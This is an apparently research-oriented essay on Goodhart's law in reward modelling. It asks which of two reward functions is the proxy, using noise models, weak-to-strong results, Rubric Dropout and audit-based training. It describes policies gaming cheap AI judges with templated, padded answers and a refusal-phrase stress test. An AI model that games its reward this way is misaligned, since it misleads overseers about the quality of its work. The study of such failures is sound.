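A function can also leave things out. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth examines Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model of this. A state of the world is a list of features, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and because resources are limited, beyond some point having more of one feature means having less of another. The "true" utility function depends on all the features, and the proxy on only some of them. Each function increases with every feature it depends on.

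If the proxy is at its maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, one could raise the proxy further by moving resources from a neglected feature to a counted one. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications and ends up putting nothing into their significance or originality.

This sounds like a strong reason to call the narrower function the proxy. But Neth also gives a small example that a developer can read in both directions. There are two features, $x$ and $y$, neither can go below zero, and

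$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The wider function is $x + y$ and the narrower one is $x$. Maximizing $x + y$ leads to the state where both features are about 3.32, with a sum of 6.64. Maximizing $x$ leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, with a sum of 4.25. What counts as harm depends on where the developer starts:

| Starting state $(x, y)$ | Sum, after maximizing $x$ | $x$, after maximizing the sum |
|---|---|---|
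| (2, 2) | rises from 4 to 4.25 | rises from 2 to 3.32 |
| (3, 3) | falls from 6 to 4.25 | rises from 3 to 3.32 |
| (4, 1) | falls from 5 to 4.25 | falls from 4 to 3.32 |
| (4, 0) | rises from 4 to 4.25 | falls from 4 to 3.32 |

Neth discusses the starts at (3, 3) and (2, 2), and the results for the other two follow from the same arithmetic. With one pair of functions, the four starts produce all four possible results of a two-way test. The narrower function looks like the hacked proxy from (3, 3), but the wider one does from (4, 0), which already has a lot of $x$ and no $y$. Since $x$ leaves out a feature in every row, that omission can't determine which function loses value.

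Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell try to identify when optimizing the narrower function must do harm. Their condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is roughly that the feasible states scoring above any given level on the wider function form a bounded set. When it holds, optimizing the narrower function can push the wider one arbitrarily low, provided that some neglected feature can fall far enough. Neth objects that the feature might not be able to fall that far. Starting from (2, 2), maximizing $x$ does no harm only because $y$ can't go below 0. If $y$ could drop to −1, maximizing $x$ would lower the sum from 4 to 3.29. Neth also objects that Compactness rules out every utility function with a lowest possible value, even though proxies can fail when there is a limit to how bad things get.

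His replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires that some neglected feature is above its minimum in the starting state, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum scores lower on the wider function than the starting state does. If both hold, optimizing the narrower function must eventually reduce the wider function below its starting value. The condition holds at (3, 3) and (4, 1) and fails in the other two rows, which matches the middle column of the table.

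Neth calls the wider function "true", but Actual Balance uses only that function's ranking of states. A developer can therefore substitute her own $g$ and get a useful warning about optimizing $f$, without believing that $g$ is the true objective. She can't use the warning to determine which function is the proxy, because it is about harm as measured by $g$.

The proxy can also be the broader function. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe two forms of a mistake they call an ignored additional cause. The goal may depend on the metric plus something else, or the metric may depend on the goal plus something else. For example, one AI judge might score accuracy alone, while another scores accuracy and friendliness. If the team cares about accuracy and added friendliness because users liked it, the second judge is the proxy.

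In some pairs, neither reward function is narrower, meaning that neither uses only some of the other's features. Neth mentions one proxy that adds up the right features with equal weights because nobody knows the correct weights, and another that depends on entirely different features that happen to correlate with the ones that matter.

### A reference plus noise

Suppose instead that one function is the other with random errors added. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as

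$$M = G + \text{noise},$$

where $G$ is the goal, $M$ is the measure and the noise follows a normal distribution. They call the result regressional Goodhart: whoever selects for high $M$ selects partly for high $G$ and partly for lucky noise.

Let $G$ and the noise be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao and colleagues give the formula for what to expect from $G$ once $M$ is known. With zero means it is

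$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

Someone who picks an answer with $M = 4$ should therefore expect a $G$ of only 2, while someone who picks an answer with $G = 4$ should expect an $M$ of 4, since the noise averages zero. It looks as though only $M$ overstates the other function's value, which would be a good reason to call $M$ the proxy.

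However, the difference comes from the units. $M$ has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so $M = 4$ is 2.83 standard deviations above average, and the expected $G$ is 2 standard deviations above average. In the other direction, $G = 4$ is 4 standard deviations above average, and the expected $M$ is 2.83 above. Both times, the number of standard deviations shrinks by a factor of 0.71, which is the correlation between the two functions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write this factor as $1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the goal.

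The model can even be rewritten with the roles exchanged. If $M$ is $G$ plus normal noise with these variances, then $G$ is exactly $M/2$ plus normal noise with variance 1/2 that is independent of $M$. A developer who sees only the pairs of scores can't tell which function received the noise.

Heavy-tailed noise, in which huge errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore, changes this. In a crude example, the noise is 0 in 99% of cases, +10 in 0.5% and −10 in 0.5%. Its variance is still 1, so the correlation is still 0.71. An answer with $M = 4$ almost certainly has a $G$ of 4. But an answer with $M = 10$ almost certainly has a $G$ of about 0, because ordinary answers with +10 noise are far more common than answers 10 standard deviations above average. Raising $M$ from 4 to 10 therefore lowers the expected $G$ from 4 to about 0, while raising $G$ from 4 to 10 still raises the expected $M$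 from 4 to 10, and changing the units doesn't remove this difference.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind by analyzing the correlation between $M$ and $G$ within the top fraction $\alpha$ of options ranked by $M$. With normal noise, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks. When $G$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, which has a thicker tail than normal noise, the correlation reaches zero at a definite point, and further selection is useless but harmless. When the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation turns negative, and further selection on $M$ does damage.

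If the overall correlation is 0.99 and the noise is normal, then by their rough rules a developer can select about the top one in 50 billion by $M$ before the correlation within the selected group is in doubt. With thick-tailed noise at the same correlation, selecting fewer than the top 14% can already be counterproductive.

Heavy tails can reveal which function contains the large stray component. If the component is random, I think that function must be the proxy.

 

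Suppose a hospital adds random numbers to its satisfaction scores before releasing them, to protect patients' privacy. Someone who already knows the original score learns nothing from the released one except the random number that was added. In this case, knowing that the released score was made from the original is enough to identify it as the proxy, whatever the hospital ultimately cares about.

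But "noise" is often only a name for the difference between $M$ and $G$. Let $G$ be a reader's general impression of a medical answer. Let $M$ be that impression plus 10 points if the answer catches a dangerous drug interaction, and minus 10 if it causes one. If these cases are as rare as those in the example and unrelated to the general impression, the scores look the same as before. The answers with $M = 10$ make an average impression but might save a life, so the extra 10 points aren't noise.

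### Training on the other's labels

A reward model trained on another model's verdicts is a clearer case of derivation, because the training records show which model supplied the labels. Gao and colleagues rely on this.

In their 2022 experiment, the copies of the gold model ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.2 billion. When the team optimized the policy by reinforcement learning instead of best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed

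$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with $d$ measured as before. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value about 2.7 times further out, compared with twice as far for best-of-*n*. (Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to the start.)

The best-of-*n* formula was chosen using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger copies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score took longer to fall. More labels also helped, but copies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

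Normal noise can't explain these curves. If the copy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold score would keep rising with the copy's score, only more slowly, but it fell. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to optimization producing answers unlike those the copy had learned from. For example, a copy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

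The experiment left open how the damage depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied this with larger and newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, with 70 billion parameters, and their copies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each copy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, used the copy to choose among increasing numbers of those answers, and recorded the highest average gold score across those numbers.

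This peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log m}$, where $m$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest copy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log m$ explained 99.0%, which made them statistically indistinguishable. For the larger copies trained on noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log m}$ fit better. Under either fit, returns diminish sharply. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log m}$ by only about 40%.

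Aouad and colleagues also derive the law from a simplified model, in which a policy's possible gain is limited by

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pm)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the gold scores, $K$ is how far the policy may move from the base policy (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence), and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A developer who lets $K$ grow much beyond $\log(pm)$ is relying on the copy for distinctions it did not learn from its labels. The paper does not test the law with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

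If a developer trained $f$ on $g$'s labels, these results can help her estimate how far she can optimize $f$ before $g$'s score stalls. They give weaker support for making $g$ the reference. Both experiments measured every gain with the gold model's score, so neither could have shown a copy to be better than its source. In both, the source was also much larger than the copies, so it's hard to say how much of its authority comes from having produced the labels and how much from its size.

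### Copies that outperform their source

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reversed the sizes. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model supervising a large one as an analogy. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

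$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0. If the supervisor were right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student would score 0.5.

In nearly every setting the students beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. In reward modelling, the task closest to our question, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Still, a reward model trained only on a weaker one's labels predicted people's choices better than the weaker one did.

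A large model can improve on the teacher it copies because it has already learned a good deal from its earlier training, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which task to do. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves bounds based on the idea that the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. Consistent with this, Burns and colleagues found that larger students, despite having more capacity to learn their supervisors' mistakes, reproduced fewer of them than smaller students did.

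The student does better than its supervisor because it copies the supervisor imperfectly. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited labels and training, it should imitate the supervisor perfectly and gain nothing. On the reward-modelling task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the labels, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors.

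Gao and colleagues treat a widening gap between copy and source as damage. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) presents a theory in which the student's gain over its teacher grows with how much the two disagree. It also cites earlier cases in which a student outperformed an equally strong teacher, so the gain doesn't require a difference in size. A developer who sees $f$ diverge from the $g$ it learned from could therefore be seeing either damage or improvement.

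Improvement isn't guaranteed. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a stylized classification problem in which the supervisor's labels are barely better than guesses. Depending on the conditions, the student either learns to classify correctly or ends up guessing at random. Even successful students inherit errors. The students that Burns and colleagues trained in the plain way had consistently high agreement with their supervisors, in many cases noticeably higher than the supervisors' own accuracy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the hope that a student will both correct its supervisor's errors and handle cases where the supervisor was uncertain. That is a demanding standard for a reward model that recovers a tenth of the gap.

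The weak-to-strong results also don't show that a strong copy is safe to train on. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately the student reward models judged pairs of answers, but did not optimize any policy against them. A copy can be more accurate than its source on ordinary answers and still be badly wrong on the unusual ones that optimization finds. In the four-answer example, A and B agreed on 98% of what the base policy wrote, and the problem arose entirely in the other 2%.

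They do undermine the step from "$f$ was learned from $g$" to "$g$ is the reference". That step is reasonable if the developer trained $f$ to reproduce $g$'s outputs, perhaps because $g$ was too slow to run on every answer. Any disagreement is then an error in $f$. But Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn the task the supervisor's labels were meant to teach, without imitating the supervisor's mistakes. Under that aim, $g$'s labels are evidence about the intended task, and $g$ is not the standard for judging $f$. The training records are identical in the two cases, so they don't show whether $g$ is the reference.

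Burns and colleagues needed correct labels, which neither model had produced, to tell whether the copy was better. A developer with only $f$ and $g$ can't make that comparison. She would need a third measure, such as new human judgments, and even then she would learn only which function does better by that measure.

### When neither came from the other

In many pairs, neither function was made from the other. This is true of two reward models trained on the same people's choices, such as those that Eisenstein and colleagues built to differ only in their random seeds. One model may be larger or trained on more data. Those might be good reasons to prefer it, but they don't show that either model was made from the other.

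Chains of copying are easier to deal with. In their chess experiments, Burns and colleagues had a small model label puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled puzzles for a larger one again, and so on through two intermediate sizes. The last model in the chain derives from the first as surely as if it had learned from it directly. (It also chose the best move more often than a model of the same size that had learned from the first one directly, especially at the largest sizes, so extra rounds of copying don't have to make things worse.)

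To tell whether one function was made from the other, a developer should look for records of whether one's scores or labels were used to train the other, rather than infer it from how often the two agree. They could agree often, even on mistakes, because $f$ learned from $g$, because $g$ learned from $f$, or because both learned from the same flawed labels. If both functions are commercial AI judges, she may never find out, because their developers rarely publish their training data in full and text written by one model can easily end up in the training data of another.

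## Taking the optimized function as the proxy

One simple rule is that the proxy is whichever function the training or selection process maximizes, and the reference is the one the developer holds out and uses only to score the results. In best-of-*n* sampling, the proxy is the function used to pick the answer. The developer can apply the rule by looking at her training logs, even if she never learns whether one function was made from the other or which is more accurate.

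The rule also matches how laboratories use the words. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse a question about a picture. The training rewards came from scoring rules that took little compute. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, graded the results, and they deliberately kept it out of training on this task. They call this grader the oracle but concede that it isn't perfect ground truth.

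### Why being optimized makes a difference

Suppose ten answers are equally good, and two judges score each one correctly except for an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer keeps the answer that the first judge scores highest. Because the answers are equally good, this is the one with the highest error, and the first judge's score for it is about 1.5 points too high on average. The second judge's score for it is right on average. If the developer had chosen by the second judge's scores, the second judge's score would be inflated instead. The judges are equally accurate, so which score is inflated depends only on which judge the developer used to choose.

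This is known as maximization bias. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) derives it from Jensen's inequality. If $Q(a_i)$ is an unbiased estimate of the value of option $a_i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i Q(a_i)\big] \ge \max_i \mathbb{E}[Q(a_i)].$$

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action open to an agent, has this problem because it uses the same estimates to choose an action and to value it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how the overestimates then spread to the estimates for other actions. Double Q-learning reduces the problem by keeping two sets of estimates and using one set to value the action that the other picks. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) describes the two sets as interchangeable, with the algorithm choosing at random which one to update at each step. The two sets therefore have different roles at each step, but neither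 keeps the same role permanently.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained policies on a reward model from one half of their preference data and scored the policies with models from the other half. The reward models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In all cases the two scores agreed closely early in training and eventually diverged, with the held-out model giving the lower score. Two models of the same size differed only in which half of the data they had seen, so the most natural explanation is that the policy had learned to exploit the model it was trained on and not the held-out one. Bai and colleagues caution that such tests aren't conclusive, because both models may fail in the same way.

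Training a policy on $f$ selects for errors in $f$ that raise the policy's score, but not for errors in $g$. This is a reason to judge the policy by $g$, even if the two functions were equally accurate before training. If $g$ was much less accurate to begin with, its errors may still be larger.

### The Rubric Dropout study

The August 2026 study by Yang and colleagues shows the divergence with AI judges. In their medical run, the held-out judge's score peaked near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. Both judges scored responses to the same test prompts, which were new to the policy, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain why the scores diverged.

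Strictly speaking, training maximized the cheap judge's grades on the training prompts and their rubrics, not either of these scores. Those grades averaged 98% over steps 400 to 600. The rule still gives a sensible answer if the cheap judge's errors carry over from one rubric to another, and the study suggests they do.

At step 600, the team compared the two judges criterion by criterion. On the medical answers, the cheap judge marked 87.7% of criteria as met and the costly judge 48.7%. For 41.5% of all criteria, the cheap judge accepted what the costly judge rejected, and the reverse happened for 2.5%. The late answers were largely template material, such as repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. In the science run, every late answer reached the length limit.

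Yang and colleagues suspected that the policy could learn such shortcuts because the rubric never changed. An answer that always opens with a tidy bulleted summary meets the criterion "well-organized" every time. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is missing. All 16 answers that the model writes to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair. The held-out judge always uses the full rubric. Its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

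| Share of criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout made little difference to the peaks but reduced the decline afterwards, and it barely lowered the training reward. Dropping about 60% of the criteria was too much, and brought the medical average down to 27.7%. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers, produced the lowest medical average of all, 27.0%, perhaps because those were the criteria the policy was learning to game.

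These comparisons are better evidence for the rule than the original divergence, because the team changed how training rewarded the policy and the decline changed with it. However, the team ran nearly every setting only once. It repeated 50% dropout on the medical task with a 4-billion-parameter model, and the two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so only one run improved. The medical gains at 8 billion parameters are smaller than the difference between those two runs, so I wouldn't put much weight on them. The science gains of 6 to 7 points are harder to dismiss.

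### What the diverging curves rule out

The argument by Yang and colleagues that a constant bias can't bend a curve downward is easy to check. Let $q_t$ be whatever quality both judges are supposed to measure at step $t$, and let $u_t$ and $v_t$ be the average errors of the cheap judge $f$ and the costly judge $g$:

$$J_f(\pi_t) = q_t + u_t, \qquad J_g(\pi_t) = q_t + v_t.$$

If $v_t$ is constant, a fall in $J_g$ can only come from a fall in $q_t$. If $u_t$ is constant too, the curves stay the same distance apart. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes a similar point about best-of-*n* sampling. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which answer scores highest, so choosing by the altered reward can't systematically lower the original one.

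In the medical run, the gap grew by 15 points, so at least one judge's error changed. But the curves show only the difference $u_t - v_t$. The policy may have learned to exploit the cheap judge, which would raise $u_t$. Or, as Yang and colleagues concede, the costly judge may penalize headed lists regardless of content, in which case $v_t$ fell as the policy wrote more of them.

"Fixed" also has to mean a constant number of points, because an unchanging rule can still produce averages that diverge. In the pass/fail exam, a model's average mark can fall while its pass rate rises.

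The comparison by criterion doesn't show which judge's error changed, because a costly judge that was too strict would produce the same one-sided disagreement. The template-filled answers are more persuasive because people can read them and see what the policy learned. The rule also adds some support, since training directly rewarded any change that raised $u_t$, whereas a fall in $v_t$ would have been a side effect.

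### The negative of a reward

The negated reward that Laidlaw and colleagues use as a counterexample is a problem for this rule too. If a developer trains on $-R$ and holds out $R$, the rule makes $-R$ the proxy, even though $-R$ could never stand in for $R$.

The rule should apply only to pairs in which one function could plausibly stand in for the other. Laidlaw and colleagues' requirement of a positive correlation under the base policy can serve as the test. Average speed passes it in their traffic simulator, where the optimized policy has autonomous cars block the on-ramps so that highway traffic moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. The pair $R$ and $-R$ fails because their correlation is −1. Since correlation is symmetric, the developer can run this test before she decides which function is the proxy.

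The entry test allows some bad assignments. Suppose she trains a medical model on doctors' grades and holds out a spelling score. The two probably correlate, because answers with careless medicine tend to have careless spelling too. The rule then makes the doctors' grades the proxy and spelling the reference, even though spelling is a poor measure of medical advice. If the doctors' grades are usually within a point of what a longer review would give, they are a far better guide than the spelling score, even after training has inflated them slightly. Holding out a score makes it less vulnerable to one kind of error, but that helps little if the score measures the wrong thing.

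### When the reference becomes the training signal

If the developer's next run trains on the old reference and holds out the old proxy, the labels swap even though neither function has changed. For example, Yao and colleagues kept Qwen3-VL-235B out of training for the picture-safety task, then used it as a judge during training on questions about charts, to check whether answers cited evidence that was really in the image. The share of outputs classed as reward hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Under the rule, Qwen3-VL-235B was the oracle in the first experiment and supplied part of the proxy in the second.

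This is a problem only if we treat being a proxy as a permanent property of a function. It can instead be a role the function has in a particular run, just as the same data can be used for training in one run and for testing in another. The function stays the same, but a score on it means something different when its role changes. In the two-way test, each function is the proxy in one run and the reference in the other.

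But the developer can't use a rule that assigns roles run by run to decide which function to train on, because neither is the proxy until she chooses. She can only use it to interpret the run afterwards. In the medical run, the costly judge was held out, so the rule supports keeping the model from around step 240. If the team had trained on the costly judge and held out the cheap one, the same rule would have supported picking the checkpoint by the cheap judge's score.

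### References that leak into training

Keeping the model from step 240 also uses the costly judge to select a policy, so by the rule that judge has become part of the proxy. The team scored about 30 checkpoints, and the highest of 30 noisy scores is probably a little too high, for the same reason as in the example with ten answers. Wahi lists checkpoint selection and repeated decisions by analysts among the ways information about a held-out set can reach an optimizer. Yang and colleagues also compared five dropout rates by the costly judge's medical scores, so its score for the best of them may also be too high. Their science task uses different prompts but the same judge. Wahi points out that new prompts can expose memorized cases and still miss a shortcut that works on the judge whatever the prompt.

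The leak can be much larger. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, deliberately fed a reference into training through random audits. They trained a small Qwen model on the scores of a small reward model, and used the average of two larger reward models as gold. Each answer had a probability $p$ of being audited. An answer that escaped received its proxy score $z_p$. An audited answer received

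$$z_g - F \cdot \max(0,\; z_p - z_g - \tau),$$

where $z_g$ is the gold score, $F$ sets the size of the fine, and $\tau$ is how far the proxy score may exceed the gold score before the fine applies.

Once gold scores had entered the reward, the team no longer considered gold a neutral evaluator. They brought in two judges from another model family, Gemma 4, and measured how often these preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. They also calculated the share of the gain in proxy score that the gold score didn't match, which they call the capture index:

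| Audit probability | Size of fine $F$ | Capture index | Win rate with outside judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.41 | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 0.20 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | not compared here | 71.4% |

With 2% audits, the capture index halved, but the outside judges found almost no improvement. The policy may have learned to score well on the gold models, or the fines may simply have held down the proxy score. Either way, a team that used gold as its only reference would have overestimated the improvement.

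A reference can be held out to different degrees. Picking one of 30 checkpoints by reference score conveys at most $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9, bits of information about the reference. The audited runs each trained on about 307,000 answers, so training used roughly 6,000 gold scores at an audit rate of 2% and roughly 61,000 at 20%. Wang and colleagues also ran a condition in which every answer received its gold score. Under the rule, gold is the proxy in that condition and the Gemma judges are the reference. At the rates in between, training optimizes both functions to some extent, and neither is a clean reference for the other.

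We can answer this objection by keeping the rule but applying it to every use of a score that affects which policy is selected. If the developer wants to use $g$ for audits or for choosing checkpoints, she needs a third function, or at least fresh prompts, for the final evaluation. Wahi recommends using an untouched final test set once the monitoring set has become part of development.

### The kind of optimizer

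Knowing which function is the proxy doesn't tell the developer how much harm to expect, because that also depends on how she optimizes it. Wahi demonstrates this with a September 2026 model small enough to calculate exactly. A system can give five outputs. $R$ is the held-out score, which Wahi calls the true reward, and $P$ and $Q$ are two alternative proxies:

| Output | Starting probability | $R$ | $P$ | $Q$ |
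|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

$P$ scores two rare outputs, d and e, too highly, while $Q$ does the same for the most common output, a. Wahi optimizes each proxy in three ways. The first, the flexible method, represents training a model's weights and can move probability freely among the outputs. It multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the proxy score and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 20, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The second is best-of-*n* sampling with *n* up to 4,096. The third represents rewriting a prompt. It can shift probability only along one fixed direction, roughly from a towards e or back, and only up to a limit.

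Before optimization, the average of $R$ is 0.309. At the end of each search it is:

| Method | $R$ after optimizing $P$ | $R$ after optimizing $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Best-of-*n* | 0.100 | 0 |
| Limited shift | 0.603 | 0.042 |

With $P$ as the proxy, only best-of-*n* sampling ends below the start. Its $R$ first climbs to 0.680, at *n* = 8, but by *n* = 100 it has dropped to 0.29, because a larger pool of answers is more likely to contain the rare output e. The limited shift does best because it can't concentrate all its probability on e. With $Q$ as the proxy, the limit offers no such protection, since the overrated output is already common. ($Q$ would fail the entry test, because its correlation with $R$ under the starting probabilities is about −0.43. For $P$ it is 0.93.)

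The choice of algorithm also matters in real training. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test that gave a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The oracle classed 48% to 53% of outputs as hacking, depending on model size, when they trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Yang and colleagues also used. The share was 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, it was 67.2% for the smallest of the three models tested and 45.5% for the largest.

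Restraining the optimizer can prevent a decline in the gold score. The unaudited runs by Wang and colleagues penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score, yet the gold score levelled off and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. The rule still makes the small reward model the proxy in these runs, so a developer can assign the roles without waiting for the held-out score to fall.

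## Taking the cheaper function as the proxy

A developer usually knows what her two reward functions cost to query before she has trained anything, so she could use cost to decide which is the proxy before she chooses which to optimize. By this criterion, the proxy is the function she can query often, and the reference is the one she can query only rarely.

According to OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law, the company wants to optimize objectives that are "difficult or costly to measure", so it often has to introduce a proxy that is "easier or cheaper to measure".

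### What a training run costs

Suppose a training run lasts 600 steps and grades 1,024 answers at each step (16 answers to each of 64 prompts), for a total of 614,400 grades. Suppose also that the cheap judge costs $0.001 per grade and the costly judge $0.02.

| Use | Grades | Cheap judge | Costly judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading every training answer | 614,400 | $614 | $12,288 |
| Checking 1,000 answers every 20 steps | 30,000 | $30 | $600 |

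Training on the cheap judge and checking with the expensive one costs about $1,214, a tenth of what training on the expensive judge would cost. In this setup, the expensive judge supplies fewer than 5% of the grades but accounts for about half the total cost.

The prices are close to real ones. Yang and colleagues list their cheap judge at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and their costly judge at $3 and $15. If a judge reads 4,000 tokens and writes 500 to grade an answer, each grade would cost about $0.0009 with the cheap judge and $0.0195 with the costly one. At these prices, the team could afford to grade every answer at every step with the cheap judge but not with the costly one.

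The gap is far wider when people are the reference. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts human evaluation at $5 a judgment. At that price, grading the whole training run would cost about $3.1 million, and the periodic checks $150,000.

Heavier optimization also requires more grades. In OpenAI's work on summarization, reinforcement learning could typically move a policy about 10 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-*n* sampling would need an *n* of around 60,000 to move as far. At the illustrative prices, choosing one answer this way would cost $60 with the cheap judge and $1,200 with the costly one.

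### When the costlier function is worth its price

Neth gives a condition for when a developer should pay to optimize the costlier function. Let $u$ be that function, which Neth calls true utility, $s_0$ the starting state, and $s^*$ the state that maximizes the proxy. Neth defines two losses:

$$\ell_1 = \max_s u(s) - u(s^*), \qquad \ell_2 = u(s_0) - u(s^*).$$

The ideal proxy loss, $\ell_1$, is how much lower $u$ ends up when we optimize the proxy instead of $u$ itself. The actual proxy loss, $\ell_2$, is positive when optimizing the proxy leaves $u$ below its starting value. If finding and maximizing $u$ takes effort equivalent to losing $c$ units of $u$, then doing so is at least as good as maximizing the proxy exactly when $c \le \ell_1$.

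In Neth's example with two features, where $u$ is their sum and the proxy is the first feature alone, $\ell_1$ is about 2.4. Suppose the developer starts at (3, 3) and $c$ is 1. Optimizing $u$ leaves her with 6.64 − 1 = 5.64, which is more than the 4.25 she gets from optimizing the proxy but less than the 6 she keeps by doing nothing. Optimizing $u$ is at least as good as doing nothing only if $c$ is no more than $\ell_1 - \ell_2$, or about 0.64. If she starts at (2, 2), optimizing the proxy already improves on doing nothing, so optimizing $u$ is worthwhile for any $c$ up to about 2.4.

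The condition is hard to apply to a training run. Neth's $c$ is a lump sum, so the developer has to add up the cost of her queries and decide how many points of $u$ a dollar is worth. She also needs the maximum of $u$, which she would normally learn only by running the optimization she is considering paying for. A short pilot run on the costly function could give her a rough lower estimate of that maximum.

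Neth also discusses a less expensive plan, "chill optimization", which is to maximize the proxy and stop when true utility $u$ starts to fall. This requires knowing only whether $u$ is rising or falling, and $600 of periodic checks might be enough to tell. Neth warns that the plan may not reach the best state, or even improve on the starting one, since $u$ can decline from the first step.

None of this helps the developer decide which function should be $u$. In the same example, maximizing the sum leaves the first feature about 0.93 short of its own maximum, so someone who treated that feature as $u$ would calculate a loss from optimizing the sum. Neth's condition compares a price with a loss, and the loss is undefined until the developer chooses a function to measure it with.

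### Combining cheap and expensive evaluations

Engineers have long combined evaluations that take few resources with ones of the same design that take many, an approach called multi-fidelity optimization. *Multi-Fidelity Methods for Optimization* (Li and Li, 2024) surveys its use in machine learning, engineering design and scientific discovery. An engineer studying turbulent flow, for example, can simulate the motion down to its smallest eddies, or use far less computing by solving equations that average the flow over time.

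In *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018), Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger sort the ways of dividing work between a cheap model and an expensive one into adaptation, fusion and filtering. Adaptation means updating the cheap model with results from the expensive one, as when a developer retrains a reward model on new human labels. Fusion means combining the models' outputs into one estimate. Filtering means running the expensive model only where the cheap one's output indicates that it's needed. Trust-or-Escalate, a 2025 method described in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), applies a version of filtering to AI judges, using calibrated confidence to decide when to pass a case from a cheap judge to an expensive one.

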